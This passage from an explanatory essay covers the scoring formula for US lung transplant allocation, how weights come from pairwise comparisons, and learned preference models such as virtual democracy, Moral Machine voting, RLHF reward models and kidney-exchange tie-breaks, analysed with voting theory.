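Each component has its own formula. If d is the number of days a patient would be expected to survive in the next year without a transplant, the original points for urgency were:

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

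For urgency, a patient expected to survive the whole year got no points, and one in immediate danger of death got nearly 25. A patient expected to survive half the year got about 4.2, because the curve was steepest for the most urgent cases. Points for survival after the transplant rose in a straight line, so a patient expected to live for half of the five years got 12.5. Urgency and later survival formally had equal weight, but a patient in the middle of both scales got about three times as many points for survival as for urgency.

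Some hard boundaries remain. A patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets all the points for children (20 of the original 100), while one who joins a day later gets none.

### How comparisons become weights

OPTN consulted people about the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two criteria at a time, on a scale from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance, because few people can say whether urgency deserves 25% or 30% of a score.

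Suppose someone rates urgency as moderately more important than survival (3), survival as moderately more important than distance (3), and urgency as strongly more important than distance (5). The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals of these values. Each criterion's weight is the geometric mean of the three entries in its row (the cube root of their product), divided by the sum of the three geometric means.

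| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria. The answers in this example are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is three times as important as survival, and survival three times as important as distance, urgency should be nine times as important as distance, but the person chose 5. The weights are a compromise between these answers. A consistency ratio compares the inconsistency with what random answers would produce. By convention, a ratio above 0.1 is a reason to ask the person to reconsider, and here it is about 0.03.

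The conversion of words into numbers is a weaker point. Taherkhani, Sepehri and colleagues (2019), in *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria*, note that the standard scale turns "very strong importance" into exactly 7, though the person may have meant only roughly 7. The choice of numbers can have a large effect. If "moderate" stood for 2 and "strong" for 3 in the example above, the weight on urgency would fall from 64% to 54%, although the person had chosen the same words. Taherkhani and colleagues used ranges instead of single numbers when they asked ten Iranian experts to weigh criteria for allocating kidneys.

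OPTN opened its lung exercise to the public in the summer of 2020. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients. Most spent only a few minutes on it, and the average was eight. Their priorities differed considerably. Hospital professionals were the only group to put urgency first. Staff of organ recovery organisations gave top priority to people who had donated an organ, while every other group put them last or second to last.

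Hospital staff outnumbered everyone else, so Alcorn also calculated the results with each of six groups counting equally. According to OPTN (2020), the lung committee, made up mostly of transplant specialists, discussed the differences and planned to repeat the exercise itself that October. A later update, OPTN (2021), gives the committee's final results. They appear here as rounded percentages, beside the public's results and the weights in the 2023 score.

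| Criterion | Public exercise, groups counting equally | Committee's final exercise | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Post-transplant survival | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| Candidate biology | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Patients under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| Previous living donors | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The 2023 weights don't match the results of either exercise. They give survival after a transplant nearly twice the weight it had in the committee's own comparisons. The committee had also asked for computer simulations of several alternatives, including one that gave placement efficiency 40% of the weight. The comparisons showed the designers what people cared about but did not determine the weights.

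### What has happened since 2023

The early results are mostly encouraging. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report that transplant rates rose in national and multi-hospital studies, though Hartwig has chaired the lung committee and so is not disinterested. Jiang and Alderete (2026) found that patients who needed a lung together with a heart, liver or kidney got transplants at a higher rate under the new score, and that their outcomes six months later were about the same as before. Estimated death rates on the waiting list rose in all three groups, but none of the increases was statistically significant. All of these are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in transplant medicine may explain part of the difference.

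One early problem concerned patients with blood type O, who can normally accept organs only from type O donors. The old order protected them by putting patients with the donor's own blood type first. Neeraj Sinha recalls in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that their transplant rate fell more than the simulations had predicted once that priority disappeared. OPTN increased type O patients' points in September 2023, six months after the score began.

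A second problem was that the organisations that recover organs, which are supposed to offer them in ranked order, didn't always do so. They sometimes skip patients to place an organ quickly, and in 2024 they allocated about 15% of lungs out of sequence. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, found that the practice had increased at around the time the new score began. Under the score, the top of the list can include patients at many distant hospitals, each of which has time to consider an offer. One member of the lung committee estimated that working through the first 20 places could take at least 11 hours.

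Minutes from OPTN (2025) show that the committee responded by examining simulations of three ways to give more weight to distance. The option that raised the weight on placement efficiency to 15% reduced the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and cut the number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. Transplant rates fell slightly for children and possibly for the shortest patients, who already wait longer and are more often women.

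Some members noted that compliance had improved in the previous two months without any change to the score and wanted to wait for more data. All 12 votes were for leaving the score alone. When the vice chair asked for a second choice in case the Board insisted on acting, nine members chose the 15% option and three abstained. The Board adopted that option three days later as an emergency measure.

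The rise from 10% to 15% understates the change, because the Board also adopted a steeper scale for distance. A patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away under the old formulas, and gets 9 points fewer under the new one. The new gap equals the urgency points given to a patient expected to survive only about 100 days of the next year.

The Lung Transplant Foundation (a patient group) and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation object that the Board made the decision without the usual prior public comment and with too little evidence. The change expires after 12 months unless the Board makes it permanent. According to HRSA, the two policies the Board approved on 6 November 2026 concerned patient safety and donor families. The emergency weights therefore appear to remain in force.

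As of late 2026, lungs appear to be the only organ that OPTN allocates by such a score. OPTN repeated the pairwise comparisons in early 2022 for kidneys (Larkin 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*) and the pancreas (White 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata*). Its committees then worked on criteria and scales and requested a first round of simulations. But HRSA told OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation (HRSA, *A Year in Review*).

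### Rules compared with observed choices

A designer could avoid choosing weights by training a model on past decisions, but the model would repeat those decisions. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that a deliberate change, such as better access for patients who have been losing out, needs some top-down element.

A model trained on the old lung rankings would have preserved the priority that people most wanted to reduce, which was distance. Before the new score existed, Stewart and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 6,466 rankings that the old priority order had produced. The model scored the patient 251 miles away at 2.85 and the less urgent patient 200 miles away at 1.61, so it corrected the worst effect of the zone boundary. But distance was still the most important criterion. Alcorn puts it at 81% of the total weight in the model, compared with 10% in the public exercise,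 where it came last. The 81% is inflated because it compares a patient at the donor's own hospital with one 4,415 miles away, but distance still counted for more than any other criterion over more ordinary ranges.

This argument applies to models trained on past decisions. A model trained on people's views about what should happen could depart from past practice without any written rule.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that also covers stated views. It objects to shaping an AI system before release to match what people have been observed to do or prefer, and proposes starting instead from axioms, which are principles that people state and agree on in advance.

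Part of their argument is that the data can be biased or incomplete. People who volunteer for a survey often differ from those who don't, and respondents may favour whichever option comes first or last. If the data omit an important influence, a model can exaggerate the effect of a factor they include, such as age or sex. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these errors. People's preferences also change in response to the system, so a model may learn from judgements that earlier versions of it helped to form.

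Rodemann and colleagues also point out that people break principles they sincerely accept. Most people agree that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, yet in experiments they often choose C over A, especially when there are many options. A model that copies their choices will reproduce these inconsistencies. One remedy is to build the principle into the questioning, so that once a person has chosen A over B and B over C, the software records A over C without asking.

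They support their case with an experiment on text from a language model. One way of choosing the model's words produced text that was statistically closer to human writing. Another did better on a measure, fixed in advance, that combined coherence with variety, and human judges preferred it for coherence 66% of the time. The experiment is awkward evidence against relying on observed preferences, however, because it uses the judges' preferences to show that the second method was better.

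Rodemann and colleagues concede that learning from people can work well when the task is clear and the aim is good performance. Their argument is most convincing about consistency and hidden assumptions. It gives a designer little help in choosing weights, because someone's preferences can be perfectly consistent whether they give urgency 30% or 70%. To choose between those figures, a designer still has to ask people. The 196 volunteers in the lung exercise were also self-selected.

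### Conflicts, gaps and missing detail

Rules can conflict even when each is sensible. Chaput and colleagues imagine a drone that can stop only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military base. A rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the country's defences require different actions. Designers can rank the rules in advance, as in a system called Ethicaa. Ethicaa discards the options that fail its most important principle, then applies the next principle to those that remain, until one option is left. This always produces an answer, but it is again a strict priority order, so a slight advantage on the top principle can outweigh a serious loss on another.

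Rules also leave gaps, because designers can't foresee every case. The lung policy now lists scarring from COVID-19 among its diagnoses, which nobody could have included before 2020. A rule can also use only recorded facts. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues doubt that designers could specify enough variables for decisions about ending life support, which depend partly on judging a patient's future quality of life. They think the problem is smaller for livers, where urgency and expected survival are easier to measure.

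When written rules leave out relevant details, their designers usually allow exceptions. A hospital that thinks a patient's lung score is too low can ask a review board for more points. This helps with unusual cases, but it brings back the individual judgement that the rules were meant to limit, and it favours patients whose doctors are good at making the request. If boards grant many exceptions, the published weights no longer describe how patients get lungs.

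Appeals work best when a decision can be reversed, but a lung can't be reassigned once it has been transplanted. An appeal can still correct the patient's score for the next offer, though the patient may die before that offer comes.

Periodic revision deals with errors that affect whole groups, and federal regulations require OPTN to review its allocation policies. But revision depends on noticing the harm. At the 2025 meeting, a federal official suggested that two months of data could show whether the new distance weights were working. A representative of the registry that analyses transplant data replied that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a change to show up that quickly. Patients who wait longer may also survive to their transplant in much worse condition, which the death rate would not show.

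## Learned models that vote for people

The best argument for a bottom-up design is that it asks people only for judgements about cases. A transplant doctor may be able to say which of two patients should get a lung without being able to write a formula that covers every pair. In a bottom-up design, people compare pairs of options, and software estimates the priorities that best explain their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of language models turned from specifying good behaviour to learning it because people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can describe it.

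Learning also saves time. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, point out that voting normally takes every voter some effort each time a new question comes up. A food programme can't ask its stakeholders to rank hundreds of charities for every delivery, and there is no time to ask anyone when a self-driving car's brakes fail. In a virtual democracy, people answer questions once, and learned models of them vote in each new case.

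A learned model also gives an answer in cases that nobody foresaw, where a set of rules may have a gap. But the answer is only a prediction, and the person the model represents has never seen the case.

### Four steps from answers to decisions

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned this idea into a system for self-driving cars that cannot avoid an accident. They started from the lack of any agreed ethical principles to program, and proposed to use people's combined opinions instead. Conitzer and colleagues had already suggested letting models of people's moral values vote. The system works in four steps:

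1. **Data collection.** Each person compares pairs of options, ideally a few dozen, which the designers describe by a fixed list of features.
2. **Learning.** Software fits a model to each person's answers. The model can score any option with those features, including ones the person never saw.
3. **Summarisation.** Software combines the individual models into a single model of the whole group.
4. **Aggregation.** When a new case arises, the summary model predicts how the group would rank the options, and a voting rule picks one.

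The third step is needed because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency. The designers run the first three steps in advance. The car would use the fourth only if every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law did not settle the choice.

### A model of one person's choices

For the second step, Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a random utility model from early research on paired comparisons. Each option has an average score, μ. When a person judges the option, they act on a score that varies around μ, following a normal distribution with variance 1/2, and they choose whichever option has the higher score at that moment. The difference between two independent scores then has variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which gives a simple formula:

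P(a over b) = Φ(μa − μb)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The 1/2 only sets the units of μ.

The average score is the weighted sum μ = β·x, where x is the option's features and β is the person's weights. Suppose a charity has two features, its need and the time since its last delivery, both scaled from 0 to 1, and a stakeholder has the weights β = (1, 0.5). Charity a has the features (0.9, 0.2) and charity b has (0.4, 0.8).

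μa = 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0

μb = 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

P(a over b) = Φ(0.2) ≈ 0.58

The model therefore predicts that this stakeholder would choose *a* about 58% of the time. The weighted sum is the same kind of formula as the lung score, but its weights come from one person's choices instead of from a committee.

To find the weights, the software looks for the β that makes the recorded choices most likely. If the stakeholder chose a over b, weights of (2, 0.5) fit that answer better because they raise its probability to Φ(0.7), or about 0.76, but they may fit other answers worse. The software therefore adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the answers and searches for the β with the highest total. This search is reliable because there are no lower peaks where it could get stuck.

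The Plackett–Luce model, a common alternative, replaces the normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side. It describes a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks each option first with probability proportional to its e^μ, then picks the same way from the remaining options. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and a gap of 0.2 between the scores gives a probability of about 0.55 that the person picks the higher-scoring option.

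### Averaging the weights

Noothigattu and colleagues built the summary model by averaging everyone's weights. If a second stakeholder has the weights (0, 1.5), the average for the two stakeholders is (0.5, 1.0). Charity a then scores 0.65 and charity b scores 1.0, so the food would go to b.

Ideally, the summary would reproduce the average of the rankings that the individual models predict. No simple formula does this, so Noothigattu and colleagues matched the average of the scores instead. They proved that averaging the weights gives the closest match of this kind.

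The two averages can lead to different decisions. Suppose one person's model puts a ahead of b by 3, and two other people's models each put b ahead by 1. The average gap is 1/3 in favour of a, so the summary model chooses a. If the three models voted separately, the first would choose a almost every time and each of the others would choose b 84% of the time, giving b about 56% of the vote. In this type of model, a large gap means the person's choices are very predictable, so one person who answers consistently can outweigh two who answer less consistently in the summary model.

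### Why the voting rule stops mattering

In the seven-ballot example, plurality chose A and the Borda count chose B. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this kind of disagreement disappears when the ballots come from a single Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model.

Their proof uses an idea they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, suppose that a Plackett–Luce model has three options with values of e^μ in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. It predicts these shares of the ballots:

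| Ranking with a above b | Share | With a and b exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 33% | b > a > c | 25% |
| a > c > b | 17% | b > c > a | 8% |
| c > a > b | 10% | c > b > a | 7% |

The share on the left is larger in every row, so a swap-dominates b. Plurality chooses a, which has 50% of the first places. The Borda count also chooses a, giving it an average of 1.35 points, against 1.07 for b and 0.58 for c.

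The theorem covers every aggregation rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule treats all voters alike, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. Under a monotonic rule, moving an option up in someone's ranking never turns it from a winner into a loser and never helps a rival. Every such rule picks the option with the highest μ, alone or in a tie. These rules include plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The single transferable vote is not monotonic, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

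The proof first shows that an option with a higher μ swap-dominates one with a lower μ. Take any two scores, u₁ and u₂, with u₁ the higher. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the chance that a drew u₁ and b drew u₂, divided by the chance of the reverse, is:

e^(2(u₁ − u₂)(μa − μb))

This is at least 1 when μa ≥ μb. Since that is true for every pair of scores, it is also true for every ranking they produce.

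Suppose that a rule accepts b and rejects a, even though a swap-dominates b. In each row of the table, take the surplus ballots on the left (about 8% of all ballots in the top row). On each of them, move b up until it is just below a, then move a down to b's old place. Every move helped b or hurt a, so monotonicity implies that a still loses. The two columns of shares have now changed places, so the profile is the original one with the names a and b exchanged. A neutral rule that accepted b before must therefore accept a now, which is a contradiction.

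Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the result using two weaker forms of dominance. Under one, *a* dominates *b* if at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. Under the other, *a* dominates *b* if at least as many voters rank *a* first as rank *b* first, at least as many rank *a* in their top two as rank *b* there, and so on down the ranking. They found that many rules still agree when the learned model orders the options consistently by either test. In their view, a designer can then defend a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules.

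That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the rules agree only about ballots that come from the model. In the seven real ballots, neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. Three people rank A > B > C and nobody ranks B > A > C, but two rank C > B > A and nobody ranks C > A > B. A model with one average score per option can't represent two camps like these. The designers settle the disagreement when they average the weights, before they apply any voting rule.

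With the summary model, removing a losing option never changes the winner under the Borda count or the Copeland rule, which is useful for repeated decisions. A food programme that used such a model could drop a distant charity that wasn't going to win without changing which charity came first.

### The Moral Machine test

Noothigattu and colleagues tried the system on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session presented 13 dilemmas, and in each one the visitor chose which of two groups the car should sacrifice. The data described each group by 23 features: whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were in total, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs.

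The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. The researchers fitted a model to each person, averaged the models' weights to make a summary model, and tested it on 3,000 new dilemmas. The summary model chose the same option as a Borda count of the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

These figures show that the summary lost little information from the individual models. The researchers couldn't check whether those models were right about the people, because nobody knew what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the new dilemmas.

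The learning step was tested on invented voters whose true weights were known. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options per case, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The invented voters behaved exactly as the Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes, which real people may not.

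The Moral Machine supplied only about 14 comparisons per person, fewer than the number of weights in each model. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few for accurate models. They cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers also inform each person's model. A drawback is that someone who answers few questions gets a model that looks more like everyone else's.

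The researchers also acknowledge that visitors may have been badly informed or in a hurry, but expect much of this noise to cancel out. More answers wouldn't fix the choice of features. The researchers ask whether a car should consider gender or profession at all, and note that the dilemmas leave out the probability and degree of harm. They present the system as a proof of concept.

### Voting with imperfect predictions

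When there are few stakeholders and no emergency, a system can skip the summary and let each person's model vote. Procaccia (2026) teaches this approach, called virtual democracy, as three steps in *Social Choice and AI*. The models' votes can then differ as much as the people's own preferences do, so the choice of voting rule matters again.

Kahng and colleagues faced this choice while building a system for a food donation programme in Pittsburgh. Their models predicted about 90% of stakeholders' comparisons correctly. The researchers looked for a voting rule that would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

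They described the errors with the Mallows model, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. A ranking with d pairs wrong has probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1 and a larger φ means more errors. When φ = 0.5, two options next to each other in the person's true ranking come out in the wrong order a third of the time. This falls to 24% for options two places apart and 11% for options four places apart.

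The Borda count is robust to errors like these. An error that moves an option by one place changes its score by only one point, and large moves are rare. When φ = 0.5, the chance that an option falls ten places or more in one person's predicted ranking is at most 0.2%. The average score can change a lot only if many people's models make large errors in the same direction.

Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart in the true rankings, the probability that the predictions reverse them is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters and ε can be any positive number. A smaller ε requires a larger gap. The theorem does not give the size of the gap in points, so they also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. In the main set of runs, the Borda count never reversed a pair when φ was 0.3 or less. At higher values it reversed some pairs,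 but these reversals quickly became rarer as the gap grew.

By contrast, Kahng and colleagues proved that errors can overturn the result of any pairwise-majority consistent rule, even when the majorities are large. If the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, such a rule must return that ranking. Examples include the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters.

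A simplified version of their proof uses 100 stakeholders and five charities. Sixty people rank A > B > C > D > E, and the other forty rank B > C > D > E > A. A beats every other charity by 60 votes to 40. Suppose the system has only predicted rankings, with φ = 0.5. In the larger group, A and B are next to each other, so the models reverse them for about 20 of the 60 people. In the smaller group, they are four places apart, so the models reverse them for only about 4 of the 40. On average, the predictions therefore put B ahead of A by 56 votes to 44, and the majority winner changes.

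The Borda count chooses B from both the true rankings and the predicted ones. In the true rankings, B has 340 points and A has 240, even though 60 of the 100 people put A first. The result is stable partly because A was already losing under the Borda count before any prediction errors. A supporter of majority rule could reasonably prefer a rule that might miss the right winner to one that reliably chooses the wrong one. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because the Borda count and majority rules measure the gap between options differently.

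Kahng (2021) adds in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* that many of the usual axioms of voting theory do not apply to standard uses of virtual democracy. If so, resistance to error should count for more in choosing a rule. Other rules that award fewer points for each lower place probably resist error as the Borda count does, but Kahng and colleagues preferred the Borda count because it is practical and easy to explain.

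Their result also assumes that the errors in different people's models are independent. This assumption may fail when all the models use the same features. If the designers forget to record whether a charity has a freezer, every model will overrate charities without one as recipients of frozen food, and adding more voters will not correct the error.

### One model for everyone

Developers of language models apply the same idea to a much larger set of options, since almost any text could be an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators read a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

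The usual method fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, so no annotator has a model of their own. It treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as random noise around a shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues object that when people really disagree, fitting the reward model is both estimation and a choice of whose view prevails.

A reward model also has to generalise further than the models in the food programme, which predict how known people would judge new deliveries. It has to cover new prompts, new answers and people who never took part.

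The link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count, which the first section showed for seven stakeholders, also holds for large populations. An answer's Borda score is then the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. When the model fits as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation behind this result before Bradley and Terry published their model. The result requires unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score, so real reward models follow the Borda count only approximately.

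Training can then turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. In theory, a fully trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(kr), where r is the reward and k is the strength of the training. If 55% of people prefer one answer to another, their rewards differ by about 0.2. If both answers were equally likely before training and k is 10, the preferred answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the model chooses it 88% of the time when it gives one of the two. A small error in the reward model can therefore greatly change what users see.

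*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that any weakness in the voting rule implicit in the training method can also become a fault in the language model.

### Which voting axioms reward models break

An option can lose under the Borda count even if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue > red > green, and two rank red > green > blue. Blue beats both of the others by three votes to two, but red gets 7 Borda points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. A language model trained on these people's comparisons would lean towards red.

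Whether this is a fault depends on how much broad acceptability should count, as with the seven ballots. Two of the five people rank blue last, and none ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the Borda count rewards blandness.

The Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies is harder to defend. Suppose blue and red are different answers to a question, and green is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of red. Without the paraphrase, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding it gives red five more points and blue only three, so red wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which easily generate many versions of the same answer. How often each version appears in the data depends partly on how the developers sampled the answers.

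Many developers unintentionally change the rule when they clean their data. If several annotators judge the same pair, they often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting the model to these labels produces the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. In the colour example, blue wins both of its contests, so this step changes the winner from red to blue.

RLHF can break majority rule. But according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. With only one answer per pair, though, there is no way to tell from the data how other people would have judged it.

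If everyone prefers one answer to another, a reward model that can give each answer any score never ranks the preferred answer lower. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this guarantee disappears when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. The model can also disagree with the majority's ranking, even when a weighted sum could have reproduced it. The result covers the Bradley–Terry model and a wide range of other fitting methods.

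Their proof begins with three options whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose 75 people have the weights (1, 0.5) and 25 have the weights (−1, 0.5). They disagree about the first feature, but all of them like the second. The 75 rank the options in the order given, and the 25 rank them in reverse. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their comparisons has weights of about (0.76, 0). The first feature is enough to explain the overall pattern, so the second gets no weight even though everybody likes it.

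Suppose we now add a near-copy of each option, and the copy of (0, 0) is (−0.001, 0.01). All 100 people prefer the copy, because its gain on the second feature outweighs the change in the first. But the differences are so small that they barely affect the fit, and the model ranks the copy lower. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the full proof relies on a nearly identical pair like this one. The proof shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed, whereas developers usually adjust them during training.

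Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this problem. In the example, the average of the 100 people's weights is (0.5, 0.5), which correctly ranks the copy higher. More generally, if every individual model scores one option above another, the averaged model does too. In this respect, the Moral Machine system was better than the pooled method that language model developers use. However, it needed enough answers from each person to fit a model, and it had only about 14 per person.

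Some alternatives work with pooled data. Ge and colleagues designed a rule based on the Copeland rule that respects both unanimous preferences and the majority's ranking where a weighted sum can reproduce it. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give each answer a single score but trains the language model directly on how often people prefer one answer to another. A related method, the maximal lottery, picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer would beat the lottery in a majority vote on average. It always picks blue in the colour example, and it gives each option a probability of one third in the earlier three-person example, where the majority preferences form a cycle.

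## Designs that combine rules and learning

A designer can write down the priorities that people agree on and learn the rest from their judgements. Anyone can read a written rule, and it still applies in cases unlike any in the training data. A learned model can supply weights that nobody could have written down with confidence. But the designer has to decide how to combine the two, and that decision can easily go unexamined.

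Existing designs differ in which parts they fix and which they learn. Some fix the goal and learn how to break ties, while others fix the voting rule and learn how each voter would vote. Developers of language models write the principles and use a trained model to apply them.

### Learned tie-breaks in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, software looks for loops of patient–donor pairs in which every donor gives a kidney and every patient receives one. Exchanges typically cap a loop at two, three or four pairs, because all its operations must happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had received a kidney.

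There is often more than one way to match as many patients as possible. For example, if pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, either swap gives two transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, which Rachel Freedman and four colleagues published in 2020, proposed breaking such ties with priorities learned from the public. At the time, a committee set the priorities in the US national exchange through a process that the researchers considered opaque and ad hoc.

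They ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017 with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy should and should not consider. Age drew 80 responses in favour and 10 against, though the question gave age as an example. Health habits such as drinking drew 53 and 5, and health problems unrelated to kidney disease drew 44 and 9. Having dependants came fourth with 18 and 5, and the researchers used only the top three.

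The researchers gave each feature two values, which produced eight types of patient. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 workers each compared all 28 pairs of types, and they fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Comparisons won | Score |
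|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 6% | 0.003 |

The adapted software solves the matching problem twice. It first ignores the types and finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the plan with the highest total score among those with that many transplants. The learned scores can therefore never reduce the number of transplants in a day's plan.

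The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, assuming that half of the planned transplants would fall through. The software matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Every type of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the software matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, so the "tie-break" could decide whether those patients got a kidney at all.

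This design keeps the main strength of a written rule, since a prejudice in the survey can't reduce the number of transplants. But giving priority to that number is itself a moral choice, and the survey didn't cover it. Respondents never had to choose between two patients of a favoured type and three others, so the researchers declined to use the scores for such decisions. They also advised against using these particular weights in a real exchange without input from doctors, patients and donors.

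### What the scores measure

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer patient i to patient j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where p is a patient's score. If that chance is 0.9, then pᵢ is nine times pⱼ, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. This ratio reflects how reliably people choose i, not how much better they think that choice is, so it does not mean that patient i is nine times as valuable. If all 289 workers thought that the same patient had only a very slightly stronger claim, the chance would still be close to 1 and the ratio of the scores would be enormous.

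The researchers raised this objection to their own method, pointing out that saving a patient of the top type need not be four times as important as saving one of the second type, even though the top type's score is more than four times as high.

The sizes of the scores can affect a decision because the software adds them up. Suppose one plan would save a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, and another would save two patients of the second type. The first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.472. The researchers also tried evenly spaced scores that kept the same order but ran only from 1 to 0.993. With those, the second plan wins by 1.998 to 1.993.

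In the simulations, however, both sets of weights led to nearly the same match rates for every type. Such conflicts must have been rare or cancelled out. The researchers concluded that the order of the types matters far more than the sizes of the scores. That is reassuring for eight types, but a real exchange would need many more ages and diagnoses, and its plans might conflict in this way more often.

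### Drawing the weights at random

A single set of scores always favours the same type of patient in a tie, even though some of the workers disagreed with the majority. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, replaced the fixed scores with a model that economists use to estimate demand for products. It assumes that people's weights on the three features vary according to a normal distribution, whose average and spread she estimated from the same survey answers. Whenever a new patient-donor pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random and uses it to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney.

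To compare the methods, she ranked the patient types from 1 (best) to 8 (worst) by the randomly drawn weights and recorded the rank of each recipient's type. Over 50 simulated runs, the median rank was 3.24 with random weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with no priorities. Each method matched about 62% of patients.

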